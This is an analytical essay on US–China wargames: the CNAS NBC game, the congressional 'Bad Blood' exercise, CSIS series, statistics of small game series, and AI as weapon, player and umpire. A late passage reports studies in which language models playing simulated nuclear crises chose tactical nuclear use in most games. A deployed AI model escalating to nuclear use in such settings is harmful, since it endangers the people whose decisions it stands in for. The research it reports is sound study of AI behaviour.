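The main dispute about "Dangerous Straits" was over the red team's opening strike. David Deptula, a retired general who had once planned for Taiwan's defence, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the strike was "unrealistic" because it practically forced Japan into the war. Two of Dougherty's teammates had similar doubts. Flournoy called the strikes on Japan and Australia strategic blunders, and Holmes had expected China to try to persuade other countries to stay out.

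Wuthnow replied that his team had assumed Japan would support the United States whatever China did, so it made sense to hit the bases while that was still relatively easy. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, the Air Force's strategy chief, also defended the move and compared it to Japan's reasoning in December 1941.

The disagreement is about whether Chinese leaders would believe that Japan might stay neutral, and a wargame with an American red team can't settle that. It also affects the report's main conclusion, because Pettyjohn, Wasser and Dougherty warned that a pre-emptive strike would prolong the war, and a red team that held back might have produced a different war.

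Hinote also said that the game "rhymes" with the Air Force's more detailed wargames. His comment is useful support because he had seen those games, but he was not a neutral judge, since in the same written response he argued for new aircraft that the Air Force wanted Congress to fund.

Other critics objected to putting the game on television at all. The hobby wargamer who blogs as Rocky Mountain Navy (2022), in *#WargameWednesday*, thought the parts of the five-hour game that viewers saw looked more like a discussion than a game, though he accepted that there had been some adjudication. He was surprised by how quickly such senior players escalated. He also pointed out that the game was put on NBC deliberately, and he wanted to know who was advocating what.

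Johnstone (2022), a commentator hostile to US foreign policy, noted that CNAS took money from the Pentagon, Taiwan's representative office and the arms makers Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. She also objected to NBC giving the public a specific year in which to expect a war.

The funding isn't evidence that anyone rigged the game, and CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control and publishes its donors' names. But the report recommended buying more long-range missiles, which Raytheon and Lockheed Martin make, and viewers deserved to know that.

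Holmes said that analysts used to set such games in 2030 but had moved them earlier because China's military was progressing faster and a Communist Party congress was due in 2027. Fontaine hoped the public would find the game informative, and Pettyjohn argued that games let people explore a terrible event safely so that they might prevent it.

### Congress plays for six days

Gallagher became chairman of the new House Select Committee on China in January 2023. On 19 April its members played "Bad Blood", a version of the NBC game shortened to fit into about two hours. The sources cited here contain no record of Dougherty having a role in this exercise or in the Air Force's 2022 Global Integrated Wargame.

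The lawmakers all played on the blue team, as advisers to the president, against two CNAS experts playing China. They chose from three military and three economic strategies and had time for only two moves, covering six days. According to Taipei Times (2023), when they asked whether American leaders could talk to their Chinese counterparts, the exercise leaders told them China had a history of ignoring the hotline. The US side tried to pass messages through American executives in China instead, and China then seized their companies' operations.

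Computer models simulated most of the fighting. Pettyjohn and colleagues reported that the United States lost more than 90 aircraft and two attack submarines, while China lost more than 150 aircraft and over 100 surface ships. China landed about 50,000 troops and lost over 40,000. The blue team ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles in three days. The published losses cover bases, aircraft, ships and troops, but not satellites or networks.

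This was a relatively good result for the US compared with other exercises, partly because the designers assumed that the Pentagon had already bought more missiles and strengthened its bases by 2027. The testimony then included a request that Congress pay for those improvements. Pettyjohn and her colleagues disclosed the assumption, but they did not rerun the exercise without the improvements, so they could not show how much difference the improvements made. They also warned that such exercises do not predict what will happen and that their findings were preliminary, since they had run this one only once. They put most weight on points that other analysis supported.

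### Did the games change any decisions?

The games reached people who make decisions. After "Bad Blood", lawmakers told the Associated Press that the exercise had underlined the danger of having no well-planned economic penalties and no consensus among allies. Gallagher is the most likely to have been influenced by a game. After "Dangerous Straits", he called for more defence agreements in the Pacific, and a year later he had his whole committee play a wargame. But he was already among the most hawkish members of Congress on China, and may have liked the game because it fit his existing views.

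The Pentagon asked for multi-year missile contracts in its March 2023 budget, a month before the lawmakers played the game. CNAS also asked Congress in its testimony to approve such contracts, which give manufacturers a reason to expand their factories. In May the committee adopted ten recommendations on Taiwan, which included building up American missile stocks. Because the Pentagon had already made its request, the recommendation on missiles is weak evidence that the game influenced the committee.

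## What can a wargame reveal about AI and future war, and what can it not?

In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty worried more that officials would ignore wargames than that they would be misled by them. Several pandemic exercises in the years before COVID-19 had anticipated the policy problems the US government later faced, but they neither prompted it to prepare nor guided its response. He wanted designers to work much harder at getting their findings to people who could use them.

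### Histories of events that might happen

Part of his answer is to choose players who can act on what they learn. Findings will not spread far if the players all come from "the converted and the choir". He wanted shorter games, because the best players can rarely spare three days. He also wanted real diplomats and allied officials to play, instead of defence staff guessing what they would do.

He also wanted designers to tell better stories. An audience will forget a slide about the blue team's logistics problems, but may remember a commander whose offensive stalled for lack of supplies. Dougherty calls wargames "narrative histories of events that might be", and thinks designers play down this storytelling because they are embarrassed that it doesn't look like proper analysis.

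Dougherty can learn even from players who dispute the scenario. If a situation makes players so uncomfortable that they argue instead of acting, it may do the same to real commanders. His example is Urban Outbreak 2019, a Naval War College game about an epidemic. Players disputed whatever did not match their own experience, even when other experts in the room vouched for it, and then overlooked resources that would have helped them. Without those experts, nobody could have told whether the players were resisting an unwelcome truth or a bad scenario.

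Dougherty defends games as stories by comparing them with history. He quotes his colleague Ed McGrady's admission that wargames are messy, unrepeatable and hard to collect data from. Dougherty replies that wars are too, yet few people refuse to learn from history because it happened only once and involved luck and foolish decisions.

This is a good answer to the objection that games are messy, but games differ from wars in a more basic way. A historian may misunderstand why Japan lost four carriers at Midway, but Japan did lose them. In a wargame, a carrier sinks because of the hit rate a designer chose and a roll of the dice. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, the report on the CSIS games, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) warn analysts not to confuse what they learned from playing with what they learned from building the model. For instance, they concluded from their modelling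 that China probably has enough ballistic missiles to cover the parking areas at every military airfield in Japan, which they could have worked out without players.

Dougherty's examples of the power of stories are also a little awkward for his case. President Clinton became interested in bioterrorism after reading the novel *The Cobra Event*, and President Reagan in computer hacking after watching the film *WarGames*. Both stories were fiction, so their influence isn't evidence that a persuasive game is accurate. Dougherty warns designers against overselling, but he makes an exception for findings so important that the risk of inaction justifies pushing harder, and the only rule he offers is "don't peddle bullshit". That exception is large, because almost everyone who designs a game about war with China thinks the stakes are that high.

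### The defeat of October 2020

Dougherty took one defeat in a Pentagon wargame very seriously. In October 2020 a US team tested the joint warfighting concept, a plan the Pentagon was developing for how its armed services would fight together. General John Hyten, then the US military's second most senior officer, said afterwards that the concept had "failed miserably" and that the red team had easily outmaneuvered the American one.

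Some defence thinkers dismissed the loss because American teams routinely lose wargames. In *Confronting Chaos*, Dougherty replied that this loss mattered because of its cause. Hyten said the concept had assumed that US forces could achieve information dominance.

A single defeat in a wargame can expose a serious weakness in a plan. If the plan works only while the communications links stay up, and one competent opponent finds a plausible way to cut them, the planners have a problem, no matter how often other opponents would fail. A victory would show only that this red team didn't find the weakness.

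The argument still depends on how the adjudicators treated jamming and hacking, which the public can't check because the game was classified. Hyten had little reason to exaggerate the failure of a Pentagon priority, so his account deserves some weight. But the game did not change Dougherty's mind. He writes that the games and analysis behind the 2018 strategy had already pointed to information systems as the biggest weakness. In the same article, he says that wargames need to represent information problems better. If so, some of the games that support his view probably represented them badly, and the errors could have favoured either side.

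### How good is an AI weapon? The designer decides

Dougherty expected AI and autonomous systems to make it harder to keep games both playable and realistic. A designer can reduce a tank to a few numbers for movement, attack and defence. For a drone that picks its own targets, the designer also has to decide how often it picks the wrong one, what it does when an enemy jams it and whether its commander can call it back. Players then have to remember these extra rules.

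The designer must also decide how well the weapon works, and the CSIS game shows how much one such estimate can affect the results. Cancian and colleagues estimated that a ship's interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting an incoming supersonic missile. They based this figure on test records and published estimates, and thought it optimistic. Ships fire two interceptors at each missile, so both miss 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the real hit rate were 50 percent, both would miss 25 percent of the time, and nearly three times as many missiles would get past them.

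Anti-ship missiles have a combat record going back decades, but a designer who adds a missile guided by a new AI system has much less evidence for setting its performance in the game. If the designer makes the missile harder to intercept, the side that has it will sink more ships. That result follows from the designer's assumption and isn't evidence that the AI works.

A game can show how people use such a weapon once they believe the numbers. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues tried this at RAND in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They adapted a commercial tabletop game about a clash between a company of US troops and Russian forces, and had participants play it once without AI and once with it. Robotic vehicles that needed a remote operator did worse than autonomous or crewed ones, which is partly to be expected because the rules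 let the enemy jam them.

But the players themselves chose to send robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts, and often as bait. They also discussed which faults engineers would have to fix before commanders would accept the machines. A computer model of the vehicles would not have produced these findings about people. Because the findings come from only two games, they are better treated as suggestions for engineers than as forecasts of how armies will use robots.

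### What unclassified games have to guess

All of the Gaming Lab's games were unclassified. Wasser linked this to the Lab's freedom to try unfamiliar scenarios. Without classified information, designers presumably had to guess what American and Chinese hackers, jammers and anti-satellite weapons could do, although Dougherty and his colleagues did not say so on their 2020 podcast.

Cancian and colleagues, who also used only public data, argue that secret data would refine a game without changing its basic outcome. Secret data can also be wrong, because few people get to check it. Classified Air Force tests predicted that the AIM-9J, an air-to-air missile, would hit 92 percent of the time in Vietnam, but it hit only 13 percent. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties because modellers assumed that Iraqi troops would fight as well as Soviet ones. Private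 commentators who looked at Israel's past wars predicted fewer casualties and were closer to the actual number.

This is convincing for missiles but much less so for cyberattacks. Secret data about a missile's range changes a number in a table, whereas a secret way into a logistics network determines whether an attack is possible at all. Military history can't show whether China has one, and even players with security clearances would know only what US intelligence had found out.

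Openness at least lets outsiders argue with a wargame's assumptions. During the August 2022 games, Mark Cancian complained to Military Times that the Marine Corps had justified a radical reorganisation partly with wargames and simulations, then said their assumptions were classified when asked about them.

### What ten games can't rule out

Most wargame series are short, and it is tempting to read too much into something that never happens in them. Suppose that an event has the same chance, p, of happening in every game, and that the games are independent. The chance that it never happens in ten games is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with ten games and no event, set this equal to 5 percent:

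(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If an event never occurs in ten games, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true chance of occurring in a game is below about 26 percent. Dougherty's red teams never physically attacked a GPS satellite or a data centre, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are rare even in games.

The calculated limit is also too low, because his games shared regular players who knew one another's habits. If ten overlapping games provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the limit rises to about 45 percent. It applies only to further games with similar players and rules, not to what China would do in a war.

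CSIS played more games than most. Its final report counts 24, though Military Times had reported 22 in August 2022. The team played its base scenario three times and then varied the assumptions. It identified 25 assumptions that could each go one of two ways, which makes about 33.5 million combinations.

In the CSIS games, U.S. losses ranged from 90 to 774 aircraft. In one game, China's entire invasion fleet sank in a single turn because the Chinese player had tried to defend the coast and invade Taiwan at the same time. If CSIS had stopped after that game, it would have drawn a badly mistaken conclusion.

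CSIS also used a core group of players who had helped design the game. They played faster and made fewer blunders but tended to settle on a few favourite strategies, so the team brought in outsiders to try others. Cancian and colleagues say their loss figures are not statistically significant projections. The series is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. For instance, access to bases in Japan made a very large difference, while better American pilot training made little.

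Cancian and colleagues agree with Dougherty that short games make the US look weaker, because they end before most US reinforcements arrive. In Dougherty's own game, which covered about three weeks, China landed more than 30 battalions, and the US then cut off their supplies.

But more time helps Taiwan only if others come to its aid. CSIS also played a game in which nobody did, and Chinese forces reached the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks. The designer's choice of how many days to play and which allies to include therefore largely determines who wins.

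This may help explain why different organisations' games disagree so much. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising*, a review of Taiwan wargames from 2016 to 2023, found results ranging from a quick Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. An invasion game also reveals little about other ways China might attack. The CSIS team ran 26 more games to study a blockade. In *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham concluded that a blockade would be risky for China and could grow into a large war.

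### AI as player, umpire and clerk

In 2020, Dougherty discussed AI as something that a game has to represent. Designers now also use AI to run games, mainly because it makes them cheaper to repeat. According to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, a typical analytical game for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Senior officials are hard to book, and Chinese or Russian ones are nearly impossible. Language models could play these roles and write dozens of opening scenarios, so that more people could afford to run games and fewer games would begin with the same worst case. One of the article's three authors works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the government, but the problems the article describes are real.

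A practitioner writes in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that AI systems now routinely draft scenarios, play a decent red team, help with adjudication and write a first version of the report. Designers can run a scenario thousands of times before any human plays it. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reported plans for US Marines and others to fight an AI-controlled opponent in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. On 30 November 2026 a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform military wargames, according to Losey (2026) in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*.

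If a thousand independent games passed without the event, the 26 percent limit in the earlier example would fall to 0.3 percent. But this figure would describe only what those AI players do under those rules. Any error in the interceptor table would affect every run, so adding runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

It is also unclear whether AI players behave like people. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, matched three leading language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, reply that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would make these decisions in a war. They suspect that the models escalate because the books and articles they were trained on contain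 far more about making threats than about backing down.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. In two versions of their game about a border dispute between nuclear-armed sides, the AI players avoided war. In a third, the designers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that this objective caused the escalation, but admit that they ran each version too few times to be sure. They want larger, controlled experiments, which would be far too expensive with human players. Their result should also worry people who run human games, because designers usually set the red team's objectives in those games too.

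Playing a wargame well is different from playing it as a person would. In *Not Yet* (2026), people beat language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields. The models' plans were plausible but less well suited than the people's to what opponents did. Newer models may well do better, but a model that won every time could still be a poor stand-in for a Chinese general, who might be tired, badly informed or afraid of a superior. Cohen makes a similar point in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), where she doubts that even a model that copied human decisions could capture how weird people are.

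Using AI as an umpire raises other problems. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the Naval War College point out that players can question a human umpire who rules that a carrier has sunk, but are more likely to accept a computer's ruling, even when it rests on guesses hidden in the code. Players may also try to beat the machine instead of the enemy. Wasser had a similar concern about digital games, telling Michaels and Gómez (2024), in *A Million People Play This Video Wargame. So Does the Pentagon*, that software "takes some of the human decision-making element away".

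Human adjudication can also be opaque, as Dougherty found when he moved his games online. A language model can at least write down a reason for each ruling, although that reason may not be what produced the ruling. Speed also matters in a classroom. Earlier games at the Army War College had strict rules and slow adjudication, with mixed results. War Room (2026), the college's online journal, describes how a few seminars used language models to respond to students' moves in detail and more quickly.

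Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested how consistently AI umpires rule. He took 378 moves from nine scripted games, kept the die rolls fixed and had the same AI rule on each move twice. When the AI started from a rulebook number that it could adjust, 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes changed. When it set the difficulty freely, 14 to 16 percent changed. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the reversals nearly cancelled out. The total number of successes changed by only eight, so checking only the total would have missed most of the reversals.

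Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, and had no human umpires for comparison. Still, his results support giving an AI umpire a rulebook. They also suggest that designers should rerun the rulings behind any important finding, which is easy with an AI and almost impossible with a tired panel of experts.

The least controversial use of AI in wargaming is sorting notes, surveys and transcripts after a game. Compton and colleagues, who are sceptical of AI umpires, would welcome this help, and so would Panda and Reddie. Faster reports would suit a designer like Dougherty, who wants to reach policymakers before the energy of a game fades. But somebody should still read the notes, because a summary of common themes could easily leave out a single player's repeated objection that the scenario was wrong.
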